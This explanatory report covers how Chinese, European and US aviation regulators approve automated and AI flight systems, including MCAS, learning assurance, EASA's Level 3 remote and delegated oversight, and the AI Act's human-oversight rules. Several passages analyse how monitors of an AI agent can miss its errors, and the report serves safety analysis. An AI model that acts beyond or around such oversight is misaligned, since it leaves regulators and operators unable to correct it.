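The EH216-S, made by the Chinese company EHang, is an electric aircraft with two passenger seats and no cockpit crew. No airworthiness rules for such an aircraft existed when the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) accepted EHang's application in January 2021, so the CAAC wrote a full set for this one design and issued it in February 2022. China presented the rules to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, and they appear in ICAO's *Special Conditions for EHang EH216-S Unmanned Aircraft System* (2022).

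Under these conditions, a remote crew selects a flight plan at a ground station and the aircraft flies it autonomously. The aircraft must detect and avoid terrain, bad weather and other aircraft, and may leave the planned route to do so. Its avoidance maneuvers must follow the normal rules of the air and stay within its structural and handling limits, and the crew must be told of any deviation. The crew can also fly the aircraft manually, but the system keeps their commands within the same limits.

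The CAAC requires flight control to work without the radio link, so safety does not depend on the crew being able to intervene. If the link fails, the aircraft must carry on by itself and respond to its own condition, and nobody on the ground can stop it during that time. The failure targets match those for conventional aircraft.

The CAAC awarded the type certificate on 13 October 2023, according to The Economist's *China approves the world's first flying taxi*. EHang's *Airworthiness Certification Process* dates the production certificate to March 2024 and the first operators' certificates to March 2025. The aircraft therefore went through the same sequence of approvals as an ordinary one, with new rules written for it where none existed.

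### MCAS and the assumption of a quick pilot

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was meant to counter this. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how it worked. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose whenever either of two angle sensors read above a threshold. Pilots could reverse this with switches on the control wheel. If the reading stayed high, MCAS lowered the nose again five seconds later.

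On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the faulty left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they did not fully correct, and all 189 people aboard died. In March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right one, and the crash killed all 157 aboard. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had faced the same fault and survived by switching off the tail's electric motor.

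Boeing had rated unintended activation of MCAS as a "major" failure. The rating relied on assumptions about pilots that Boeing drew from FAA guidance and applied to all its models. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it without unusual skill or strength. It also assumed that they would re-trim at once to relieve the force on the controls and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser.

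Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would react, but it simulated only the tail movement. On the accident flights, the false sensor reading also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that pilots on all three Lion Air and Ethiopian flights responded differently than Boeing had assumed.

If Boeing had rated the failure catastrophic, the ban on single points of failure would have prevented it from letting one sensor trigger MCAS. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors. Dan Elwell of the FAA told Congress that MCAS cannot operate if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and that it acts only once unless the problem has been fully resolved (Shepardson, 2019).

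### Why the accepted systems were acceptable

Auto GCAS, the Airbus mode and Autoland each have a narrow trigger and a short list of actions. The EH216-S has a broader trigger because it acts throughout the flight, but a person picks the route beforehand and the aircraft can leave it for only a few reasons. Engineers built all four to written requirements, so the authority could judge their behaviour before any passenger or pilot depended on it. Automatic flight-termination systems, which destroy a rocket that strays off course, follow the same pattern.

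MCAS also had one trigger and one action, and its software met its requirements. The requirements were wrong because they let one faulty sensor start the action and let it repeat without limit. The safety assessment relied on the crew to compensate. Auto GCAS and Autoland are instead designed for a pilot who may be unable to help, and the EH216-S must keep flying safely when its remote crew can't reach it.

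An AI agent with access to the controls would have neither a narrow trigger nor a short list of actions, and its designers might propose a human supervisor to compensate. After MCAS, a certification authority has good reason to ask how they tested the supervisor's responses, and whether the test included the confusion of a real failure.

### Who answers for the flight

Under US law, the pilot in command is directly responsible for an aircraft's operation and has final authority over it (14 CFR 91.3). In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any rule as far as the emergency requires, but must explain the violation in writing if the FAA asks. The King Air's operator relied on this section to justify using Autoland outside its approved limits. The Air Current judged that the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed if the landing had failed, whether or not they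 knew enough about the system to supervise it.

The operator ranks above the pilot and is the company or person with the authority to start, conduct and end flights. In *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, written for the standards body ASTM, Blanks, Cook and colleagues distinguish authority from responsibility (the duty to complete a task) and accountability (the obligation to answer for what happened). In their view, an operator can delegate authority and responsibility to automation, but only people and organisations can be accountable. They compare this to an airline that uses an outside repair shop but remains accountable for the maintenance.

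An airline can inspect a repair shop's work against the airline's own approved procedures. Blanks and colleagues argue that to answer for an automated decision in the same way, the airline must be able to see how the system decides and configure it to follow company procedures. They leave open how far the manufacturer should share accountability for its software's decisions. An operator could configure Autoland's successors to avoid certain airports, but it is much harder to see how an operator would configure a language-model agent and know that the agent would follow the setting.

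When an aircraft has no pilot aboard, the usual solution is to put one on the ground. Reliable Robotics, which is automating a Cessna cargo aircraft, told The Air Current that it expects the pilot in command to work remotely, with the same accountability. International standards take the same approach. AIN's *International Skies Open Wider to Drones with ICAO's Latest Regulations* (2024) reports that ICAO's council adopted standards for remotely piloted aircraft in April 2024. The standards accompany a system of remote pilot licences and, according to Unmanned Airspace, require the operator to hold a certificate much like an airline's.

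The older rule for pilotless flight is Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs international civil aviation. An aircraft capable of flying without a pilot may do so abroad only with special authorisation from each state it flies over, and must follow the terms of that authorisation. States must also ensure that such flights do not endanger civil aircraft. The rule dates back to a 1929 amendment to an earlier treaty. ICAO's *Development of UAS Regulation* applies Article 8 to all unmanned aircraft, including fully autonomous ones. Article 8 does not prohibit these aircraft, and a state may allow them over its own territory, as China has done.

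An agent would raise a problem that neither Article 8 nor the remote pilot solves. Blanks and colleagues point out that under US regulations only the pilot in command, not the operator, may break rules in an emergency. Autoland already takes actions that would normally require that power. It may fly through restricted airspace and it ignores controllers' instructions, with the pilot unconscious and nobody invoking section 91.3. Regulators knew of these deviations when they approved the design, so in effect they agreed to them in advance. Blanks and colleagues ask whether operators could likewise write contingency actions into the procedures that the regulator approves. That would cover deviations somebody had foreseen, but a pilot in command would have to authorise any new one that an agent devised in flight, unless the law began to license AI systems as it licenses pilots.

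## What has Europe proposed for AI that acts alone?

EASA has been extending its approval of equipment to cover AI, beginning with systems that advise people or work beside them. No European regulator has proposed licensing an AI system as if it were a pilot. In June 2026, EASA published a draft concept paper on systems that act while the human user is far away or absent. The paper describes what EASA may ask of companies but is not binding. Only the earlier work has become a proposed rule.

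Europe's proposals all depend on solving the problem shown by the flare network, which passed its tests and then pushed the nose down at 22 feet. EASA told Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026 that the behaviour of learned systems may be "difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements", the step-by-step derivation that DO-178C relies on. EASA's substitute is learning assurance, in which the applicant shows that the data were suitable, the training was controlled, and the trained model also works on cases it was not trained on.

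### Learning assurance, step by step

Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. The left arm goes down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right arm goes back up through tests, each of which checks one level of requirements. For machine learning, EASA draws a W, made of two Vs. The first V covers the data and the training, and ends with a model that has passed its tests on a development computer. The second covers converting that model into software for the aircraft's hardware and testing it there.

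EASA worked through the W on paper with the Swiss company Daedalean, whose camera system spots other aircraft (Aviation Today, 2021). A simplified detector, with invented numbers, illustrates each stage. It scans the sky ahead of a small aeroplane and draws a box on the pilot's display around any aircraft it finds.

The engineers first declare the conditions in which the whole system is meant to work, called its operational domain. These might be daylight, clear of cloud, with other aircraft up to 5 kilometres away. The engineers then restate these conditions in terms of the images the network will receive, which gives the network's operational design domain (ODD). If each camera pixel covers a fiftieth of a degree, an aeroplane with a 10-metre wingspan is about 14 pixels wide at 2 kilometres and about 6 at 5 kilometres, so the network must handle aircraft 6 pixels wide. The ODD also includes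 conditions a pilot might never mention, such as vibration and dirt on the lens.

The declared domain determines what data the team needs. If the engineers distinguish four distance bands, five types of aircraft, six backgrounds, four positions of the sun and three grades of visibility, they have 1,440 combinations. A collection of 144,000 images would average 100 for each, but images from real flights are not spread so evenly. The team may have thousands of pictures of aircraft against blue sky and none of a glider over snow with the sun behind it. The data requirements therefore set a minimum for each combination, along with rules on label accuracy and a record of each image's source. EASA does not prescribe sources or methods of collection. In an interview in MAPFRE Global Risks' *AI and aviation* (2026), it said its guidance is built on the ODD and a set of quality requirements that any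 data must meet.

The team then divides the images into three sets, one to train the network, one to compare different versions of it, and one kept aside for the final test. All images from the same encounter have to go into the same set. At 30 images a second, a 20-second encounter yields 600 nearly identical images. If some are used for training and others for testing, the network can score well merely because it has trained on the same encounter. Because images from one encounter are so similar, a test set of 90,000 images from 150 encounters is closer to 150 tests than to 90,000.

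The final test measures generalisation, which is how well the network does on data it did not train on. If it misses 1% of the aircraft in the training images but 4% in the test images, and the requirement is 2%, it has partly memorised its training data, and the team must collect more images or use a simpler network. The team also needs a new test set, because the old one no longer gives a fair result once it has been used to guide the design.

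The second V begins when engineers convert the network for the aircraft's computer, which may store each weight in 8 bits instead of the 32 used in development. The rounding changes the outputs slightly. If the system draws a box around any aircraft the network scores above 0.5, one that scored 0.503 on the development machine might score 0.498 in the cockpit and get no box. So the team repeats the test on the target hardware, checks that every output arrives in time, and then tests the complete system against the requirements at the top of the W.

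The network is only part of that system. The safety assessment in EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* also covers a check for images unlike anything in the training data and a conventional tracking program that combines the network's detections over time. Combining detections helps less than it would if misses were independent, because a glider that is invisible against snow in one image will be invisible in the next. With independent misses, a network that missed an aircraft in one image out of ten would miss it in five successive images only once in 100,000 cases.

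This process would probably have caught the fault in the flare network. The network's domain was a single number, the height, and requiring test data at every foot would have put several tests between 20 and 24 feet. Nobody can list a camera's domain so completely. If glare matters in a way the engineers did not think of, no data requirement will cover it, and the gap will remain even if all 1,440 combinations are full. EASA also does not specify which tools and processes applicants should use to meet its objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a method for part of this work, deriving the ODD from a description of the planned operation.

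### The first proposed rules

Companies with a learned system need not wait for a rule, because EASA can write a special condition, an extra requirement for one design. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) records that the agency was already using its concept papers for this purpose. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, the reason was that EASA had concluded that the specifications for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover explaining an AI system's behaviour to its users or assessing its ethical effects.

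EASA published its first general proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It would create one set of specifications on "AI trustworthiness" for all of aviation, covering assurance, human factors and ethics. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the proposal concerns AI-based assistance and human–AI teaming, which are Levels 1 and 2 on EASA's scale. At these levels, a person either makes the decisions or supervises a system that makes some of them.

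The proposal is cautious even within those levels. EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it would at first limit how critical an AI system's function may be, and that no safety-related system may keep learning in service. Developers may retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version through a documented change process. The proposal would therefore exclude the adaptive flight controllers that researchers once hoped to certify, but every aircraft would carry the model that passed the tests, as the W requires.

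EASA announced a three-month consultation, but comments did not close until March 2026, according to AVweb. By September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to them. A second notice is meant to connect the general specifications to the regulations for each kind of aviation activity. EASA had planned it for 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, but had not published it by September.

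The second step is larger. EASA's description of the task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that the agency intends to amend, including those on aircraft design, air operations, aircrew and drones. Until it does so, the specifications will state what makes an AI system trustworthy without changing who must be on the flight deck. The task is also based on Issue 02 of the concept paper, which stops at Level 2, so a binding rule for AI that acts alone would need further work.

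Manufacturers also need a method for meeting the specifications, and they expect to find it in ED-324/ARP6983, the joint European and American standard for systems that contain machine learning. Its publication date has moved. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European standards committee responsible, still lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides from June, gives the same date. The committee plans to follow the standard in June 2027 with worked examples and an analysis of what it lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A company whose flight controller learned this way in a simulator will therefore have a standard for machine learning before it has settled guidance on its own method.

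### Level 3 in the concept paper

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. Issue 02, from March 2024, covered only machine learning. The new draft adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, in which a program draws conclusions from an explicit store of facts and rules, and extends the guidance to Level 3. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024), Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, described two planned additions for that level: human supervision for Level 3A, and a way to reduce the risks of unsupervised automation for Level 3B. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a lay guide to the draft's opening chapters, calls the resulting concepts remote oversight and delegated oversight.

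Under remote oversight, a person at a distance steps in only when the system raises an alert. Suppose one operator looks after several delivery drones, each flying at 20 metres a second. If the operator needs 15 seconds to notice an alert, understand it and send a command, the drone covers 300 metres in the meantime, so the alert has to come at least that far ahead of the danger. The system may also fail to raise an alert. The lamp classifier that Luettig and colleagues built was wrong about electric motors with complete confidence, and a drone that raised alerts only when its own confidence fell would have sent none in the same situation. EASA's September paper urges authorities to ask whether the human role is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations", and MCAS is a good reason to ask. The 737 pilots could at least feel the aeroplane pitch, which put them in a better position than an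 operator who has watched a quiet screen for three hours.

Under delegated oversight, an independent system replaces the human operator who monitors the AI, and intervenes when the AI goes wrong. The calculation is similar to the one for the two steering channels. If the AI makes a dangerous decision once in 10,000 flight hours, and the oversight system misses one such decision in a thousand, a dangerous decision gets through once in 10 million hours. That would be just inside the limit for a hazardous failure on a large aeroplane, but 100 times too often for a catastrophic one. Even this result requires the two systems to fail independently. If both rely on the same camera, a dirty lens can make both fail at once.

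The oversight system also needs criteria to check the AI against. Engineers can specify that an aircraft must stay clear of terrain and keep enough fuel to land, and conventional software can enforce such limits. A human captain can also ask why a colleague chose an odd airport and judge the answer. To do the same, the oversight system would need judgement that is hard to specify, and would then itself need learning assurance or something like it. Delegated oversight is therefore most convincing for AI whose worst mistakes engineers can describe in advance as limits, and weakest for an agent whose plan could stay within every limit and still be a bad one.

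For Level 3, much of the safety case shifts to what EASA calls AI safety risk mitigation. Some uncertainty about a learned system remains after all the work on data and testing, so the design must limit the consequences by confining the AI to a narrow domain, monitoring it, or giving it a backup. EASA's Issue 02 devoted two of its 283 pages to this subject, against 38 for learning assurance, which made sense while a person was supervising. Soudain's plan for Level 3B centered on this kind of mitigation. In air traffic, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues went beyond the earlier guidance, using a gap analysis of it to draft preliminary guidelines for highly automated systems.

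The guidance also covers the period after approval, when EASA expects operators to watch for declining performance and for conditions that drift away from the training data, such as a new type of drone that the traffic detector was not trained on. A pilot on board may report an unexplained missing box on the display, but when nobody is on board, the only evidence will be what the system recorded.

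### Credit for making flight safer

Safety assessments traditionally cover the effects of equipment failure but give no credit for accidents the equipment prevents. For small aeroplanes and small helicopters, an EASA certification memorandum on "net safety benefit" already lets the authority credit equipment that makes flying safer when setting its development assurance level. The proposed Issue 03 would extend this to AI. As mefby describes the draft, an applicant who shows that a system makes the operation safer overall could have the system's level reduced by one. The reduction would not apply to the most severe failure conditions or go below a fixed minimum, and a board within EASA would decide each case.

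For conventional software, dropping one level, from C to D, removes more than half of DO-178C's objectives. The argument for allowing such a reduction for the traffic detector is that the full cost of Level C could keep it out of private cockpits. Private pilots find other aircraft mostly by looking out of the window, and without the detector they will go on relying on their eyes. Regulators accepted a similar argument for Autoland, where the alternative was an aeroplane with an unconscious pilot.

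The comparison gets harder when AI replaces people who are doing the job well. The detector adds to the pilots' own lookout, so its benefit is plausible, though pilots who trust it may look out less. An applicant seeking credit for replacing an airline crew with AI would have to show that flights are safer without the crew, and a fair comparison would count the emergencies that crews resolve and nobody hears about. The draft, however, offers no credit for systems with catastrophic failure conditions, which include any agent with access to an airliner's flight controls.

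### Language models and general AI

EASA's 2025 slides, which Waller presented to an ICAO audience (*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*), classify large language models as hybrid AI, a mixture of learned and symbolic methods. Issue 02 left such models for later. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 covers them and allows applicants to use ready-made ones, with strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of their performance. In the MAPFRE Global Risks interview, EASA also named the integration of large commercial models as a challenge for the next ten years, and its September 2026 conference had sessions on them.

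A company that buys a ready-made model cannot do most of the first V, because it did not choose the training data, may not know what they were, and cannot rerun the training. It can still declare an ODD and test the model. For example, if the model reads notices of closed runways and flags any that affect a planned landing, the ODD is notices in a standard format. A team can collect several thousand of them, have dispatchers mark the right answer for each, and count the model's mistakes, which gives good evidence for a system that helps a dispatcher.

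The same model would be much harder to test as an agent with 20 tools and an instruction to get everyone safely to the ground. Its inputs would include every message from a controller and every result its tools return, and those results would depend on what it had just done. The team would have to declare a domain for the agent's own behaviour as well as for its surroundings.

The draft also excludes artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that could do any task a person can. According to mefby, EASA puts it "outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified" and covers only AI built for specific jobs in defined contexts. Language models are hard to classify under this rule because a general-purpose model can be given a narrow job. If classification depends on the job, as the treatment of ready-made models suggests, an agent that only plans diversions could fall within the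 draft. For an agent with an open-ended instruction to run the flight, an applicant probably could not declare a domain. Soudain's 2024 slides had a box for "autonomous AI" beyond Level 3, marked with a question mark. EASA would take it up only if it proved acceptable under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it misbehaves, avoid relying on it too much, override its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

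This requirement applies to aircraft indirectly. Article 108 of the Act amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main law on aviation safety, so that future detailed aviation rules must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA's 2023 roadmap, which discusses the corresponding article of the draft Act, lists the affected rules as those on airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first attempt to carry this out. A later amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's deadlines. SAIG, a website on AI regulation, gives the new ones as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The Commission's consolidated text of July 2026 keeps Article 14's requirements. For aircraft, the pace of EASA's rulemaking matters more than either deadline, because the requirements take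 effect through aviation rules.

Remote oversight can meet Article 14 fairly easily if the operator has the time and information to intervene. Even then, "stop" needs some interpretation, because an aircraft cannot halt where it is as a factory machine can. Its safe state has to be a landing. For a small drone, this may mean landing in the nearest clear field. For a passenger aircraft, it means something like Autoland, so the stop button would start a second automatic system.

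Delegated oversight is harder to fit to Article 14, although mefby reports that EASA designed both forms with the article in mind. The article requires measures proportionate to the system's autonomy and context, and it allows the developer to build them into the system, as with an independent oversight system. But the article says the purpose of these measures is to enable people to oversee the system, and a system that supervises another with no person involved does not obviously do that. EASA could resolve this by keeping someone on the ground who can recall an aircraft or suspend a whole fleet, which would bring Level 3B closer to 3A. China accepted a weaker form of human control for the EH216-S, whose remote crew cannot stop the aircraft if the radio link fails.

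### The pilots' objection

European pilots' associations want much tighter limits on AI's authority. Their umbrella body, the European Cockpit Association (ECA), told Halldale that human operators "must remain the sole decision-making authority", and warned against rules that could be read as granting AI operational authority, "even limited", where safety is at stake. It also considers any system unsuitable if people cannot follow how it reaches its outputs. It argued that an AI system that leaves its design domain may stop answering or make up a solution without telling the crew.

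This objection applies to the November proposal as well as the June draft, because the proposal covers Level 2B, where the AI system makes some decisions itself. Under the ECA's principle, EASA could approve AI that informs and recommends, and perhaps AI that carries out what a pilot has decided, but not a virtual co-pilot that makes its own decisions.

In the same article, EASA answered that it classifies systems by their authority and sets the assurance it requires according to the possible harm. It described the initial cap on criticality and the ban on learning in service as deliberate boundaries, and pointed to design requirements meant to let operators understand a system's limits and intervene. These measures reduce the harm an AI system could do with its authority, but they don't address the ECA's view that it should have no authority.

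The ECA also asks regulators to certify AI to the same standards as any other aircraft system, and those standards already allow machines some authority. On an A350, the autopilot flies the avoidance manoeuvre without waiting for the crew. The ECA's complaint about opacity gives a reason to deny authority to AI but not to that autopilot. Pilots can learn what the autopilot will do because engineers wrote out the manoeuvre, but nobody can teach them what a trained network will do in every case. If learning assurance and explanations to the crew can supply enough of that knowledge, the objection is much weaker for narrow functions. It remains strong for an agent that makes up its own sequence of steps, because a pilot might have nothing stable to learn.

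Other aviation professionals have doubts too. In an EASA survey of aviation professionals on the ethics of AI, 66.7% of respondents rejected at least one of the scenarios, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

### When approvals might come

EASA has published target dates since its first AI roadmap in 2020. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* reported the early dates, some of which reflected the industry's hopes.

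| Step | Date under the first roadmap | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| First approval of an AI system | 2025 | Expected early in 2026 |
| Guidance on Level 3 | 2024 | Draft in June 2026 |
| Final rules for Levels 1 and 2 | 2026 | First proposal awaiting EASA's responses; second to come |
| Final rules for Level 3 | 2028 | Concept paper only |
| Large airliners with one pilot | 2030 | No Level 2 approval expected before 2035 |
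| Fully autonomous large airliners | 2035 | Level 3B expected in 2050 |

The 2025 date still stood after the 2023 roadmap. *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reported that Soudain said in October 2024 that EASA's framework would allow a first Level 1 certification in 2025. CAPA later reported that Soudain expected an AI-based traffic detector in early 2026. In February 2026, EASA still described such detectors as among the most advanced applications but did not mention an approval.

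The first AI system that EASA certifies may be one that warns of runway overruns, as Dubois expected in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*. One design uses a network that imitates a slow, detailed simulation of the landing, so its developers can check any of the network's answers against the simulation, much as Christensen and colleagues checked their collision-avoidance networks against a table. The traffic detector has no such reference, and an agent that chooses its own actions is even further from having one.

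EASA's long-term dates have moved more than its near-term ones. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 or Level 3A approval before 2035, and Level 3B approvals in 2050. EASA's own forecast of February 2026 is broadly consistent with this, placing Level 2B and Level 3A among the challenges of the next ten years. It put learning in service and, "if deemed appropriate", the move from advanced automation to true autonomy 15 years or more ahead. In its interview, EASA foresaw an entirely new strategy for managing the risk of that move.

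## How does the United States approve AI without an AI rule?

The FAA has no counterpart to Europe's NPA 2025-07. It approves learned systems one project at a time under existing rules, and expects to develop general guidance from those projects. A company with a trained network can apply without waiting for a standard, but it has to work out with the FAA what it must prove.

### One learned function, start to finish

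As a first step, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, encourages companies to disclose their use of AI early in development. The agency plans to involve its own staff directly in these projects because they are novel.

The FAA then opens an issue paper, which records the question, both sides' positions and eventually what they agreed. If no rule covers a feature, the FAA can write a special condition for that design, as China's regulator did for the whole of the EH216-S. If the rule is adequate but the usual way of showing compliance does not work, the two sides agree on another. The FAA expects its existing rules to be adequate for trained networks, so most of the negotiation should be about evidence.

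The avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace took a function called Recommended Cruise Level through this process. The function suggests the best altitude for the flight to pilots, using a small neural network in place of a slow conventional calculation. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that Collins chose it because little was at stake. If the network gives 35,000 feet when the conventional calculation gives 37,000, the flight burns some extra fuel, and the pilot can ignore the suggestion. The function was Level D, the lowest level that requires any assurance work.

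Collins first sent the FAA a white paper describing the network's design, its operational design domain, the source of its training data, how it was trained, and test results for accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence would satisfy the rules and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. The network got no easier treatment for being only one part of a larger program.

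All this took more than a year. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Kyle Ford of Collins, who told a conference panel, "The goal was to test the certification path itself." Both accounts come from Collins employees, Ford and Cofer, and neither reports that the function has entered service. They are still good evidence that the FAA will agree to a means of compliance for a learned function under today's rules.

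The choice of function made the task easier. The slow calculation can give a correct answer for any input, so Collins could check the network against it on as many inputs as it wanted. Level D also exempts applicants from the objectives that are least suited to neural networks.

### What the FAA wants to measure

The FAA has described to manufacturers, in a series of technical meetings, what it wants to know about a trained model. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics:

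- precision, or how closely the outputs match the expected ones in the data
- behaviour, both inside the declared domain and outside it
- expected error in use
- the statistical confidence behind the results
- sensitivity, or how much the output moves when the input changes slightly
- completeness of the data across all valid inputs

Applicants would write requirements for each and then show that the system they deliver meets them.

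The flare network that pushed the nose down at 22 feet would fail on sensitivity. The correct command changes by 0.1 degrees per foot of height, but the network's command changes by 2.1 degrees per foot between 20 and 22 feet, and by 1.9 degrees per foot in the opposite direction between 22 and 24 feet. Because the network has only one input and four units, an engineer can calculate every slope from the weights and would find the fault even without testing near 22 feet. A camera network has too many slopes to list, so engineers would have to sample them or prove a cautious upper limit on their size.

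It is hard to see how these measures would apply to an agent. Expected error requires a right answer to compare with, and sensitivity requires a scale for how far apart two outputs are. Suppose a reworded weather report leads an agent to divert to Colorado Springs instead of Denver. Nobody has a scale for measuring whether that change is small or large.

### A tool, not a copilot

The FAA's roadmap sets out seven principles. They include using existing requirements unless they prove inadequate, relying on industry standards, and gaining experience with low-risk uses before harder ones. The most important principle for AI that acts without human approval is to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer, never as a person. The FAA writes that AI "cannot be a copilot but can perform autopilot functions".

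EASA calls its Level 2 "human–AI teaming", but the FAA has since told designers to avoid the words "teaming" and "assistant". The FAA holds that when automation takes over a job that people used to do, responsibility shifts from the human operator to the system's designer, and that describing AI as a colleague obscures this. It also worries that such language will lead pilots to expect a machine to fail the way a person does.

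The FAA's principle assigns accountability more clearly than EASA does. If an agent flies badly, its designer and maintainer are responsible, unless the law assigns responsibility to someone else. A company can accept that for a cruise-altitude network it has compared with a known calculation thousands of times. An agent whose next step it can't predict would be a much larger risk, and the principle may keep such agents off aircraft simply because no manufacturer wants the liability.

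The FAA also separates learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. It treats learned AI like any other design and requires assurance for each new version. Learning AI might need new regulations, such as a requirement for repeated certification, and the FAA made it a low priority. An agent built on a language model is hard to classify. Its weights may never change, but if it keeps notes from one flight to the next, those notes can change its behaviour. The FAA would have to decide whether the notes are part of the approved design.

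### After the roadmap

The Air Current, which reported the roadmap's quiet release at a specialists' meeting, judged that the FAA had long ago ceded leadership on AI to EASA. For late 2024, the roadmap scheduled drafts of a policy statement on disclosing AI and a memo of considerations for machine learning. Position papers on particular uses were to follow in early 2026. None of these seems to have been published. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment*, a web page dated 28 September 2026, listed no drafts, though it would not show those whose comment period had already closed.

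The FAA has continued its technical meetings. At the August 2025 meeting, the committee writing the joint machine-learning standard presented its work in SAE International and EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Research for the agency has also continued, including a final report on verifying AI in critical airborne systems, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026).

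The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) is the most useful document for systems that act without human approval, though it is not specifically about AI. The FAA argues that designers automate tasks, not aircraft, and that a broad term like "autonomous aircraft" does not help anyone write requirements. An applicant has to say which tasks the system performs and to what extent. The FAA defines four categories. The examples in the last column are illustrations, not the FAA's own.

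| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot do the task? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes | Display that marks nearby aircraft for a pilot who is looking out |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conventional autopilot |
| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes | Autoland with a capable pilot aboard |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No | EH216-S flight control after the radio link fails |

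The categories apply whether or not a system contains machine learning, so the American scheme covers Autoland even if EASA's does not. Autoland does not fit neatly into one category, though. The pilots over Colorado could have taken control, which suggests "alternative". Garmin designed the system for an unconscious pilot, and in that case nobody could take control, so the same landing would in effect be "autonomous".

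For that last category, the FAA requires automation to "reliably identify and execute appropriate behaviors for all possible operational conditions", because nobody can step in. This strict requirement is the closest thing in American policy to a published test for AI that acts without human approval. Autoland would fail it because of the gaps that regulators accepted to help an unconscious pilot. An applicant could narrow "all possible" by limiting where and when the aircraft flies, but the FAA notes that aircraft occasionally meet conditions outside the limits designers and operators planned for, and that it relies on pilots to manage them.

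The FAA also suggests breaking a large task, such as navigating, into smaller ones. For the agent that must get everyone down safely after a loss of cabin pressure, designers could list descending, picking an airport, planning a route, talking to controllers and landing, and write requirements for each. But the agent's purpose is to decide which of these to do, in what order, and when to drop one. That decision would have to be listed as a separate task, and the agent would have to make it autonomously because the pilot is unconscious. Breaking up the larger task helps with the individual steps, but not with the decision-making that makes the system an agent.

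The FAA also wants a single integrator to take responsibility for the whole aircraft system, in which it includes ground stations and outside service providers. An aircraft maker could use a language model that runs in another company's data centre, but it would have to answer for that model as it does for the parts on the aircraft itself.

### The FAA and EASA compared

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and Collins, call Europe's approach top-down and the American one bottom-up.

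| | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Order of work | General guidance first, then approvals | Individual projects first, then general guidance |
| Classification | One level for the AI system, by its authority | One category for each automated task, with or without AI |
| Where to start | No AI at assurance levels A or B | Low-criticality functions, such as Level D advice |
| Learning in service | Excluded for now | Left to research; may need new regulations |
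| Main worry about the joint standard | That it will arrive too late for EASA's rules | That it focuses on the development process more than on the finished model |

The two regulators are closer in practice than their methods suggest. Both would begin with frozen models in modest roles, and neither lowers a network's assurance level just because it is a small part of a larger system. Both sit on the committee writing ARP6983, whose first edition will cover only Levels C and D. The committee has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B, so that edition will not help anyone who wants to give a learned system control of an airliner in the United States or Europe.

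The last row of the table matters more for agents. A company that buys a ready-made language model cannot supply much of the evidence that EASA's learning assurance calls for, so the FAA's focus on the finished product ought to suit it better. The company would still need measures that make sense for an agent, and the FAA plainly wrote its six for networks that turn one input into one output.

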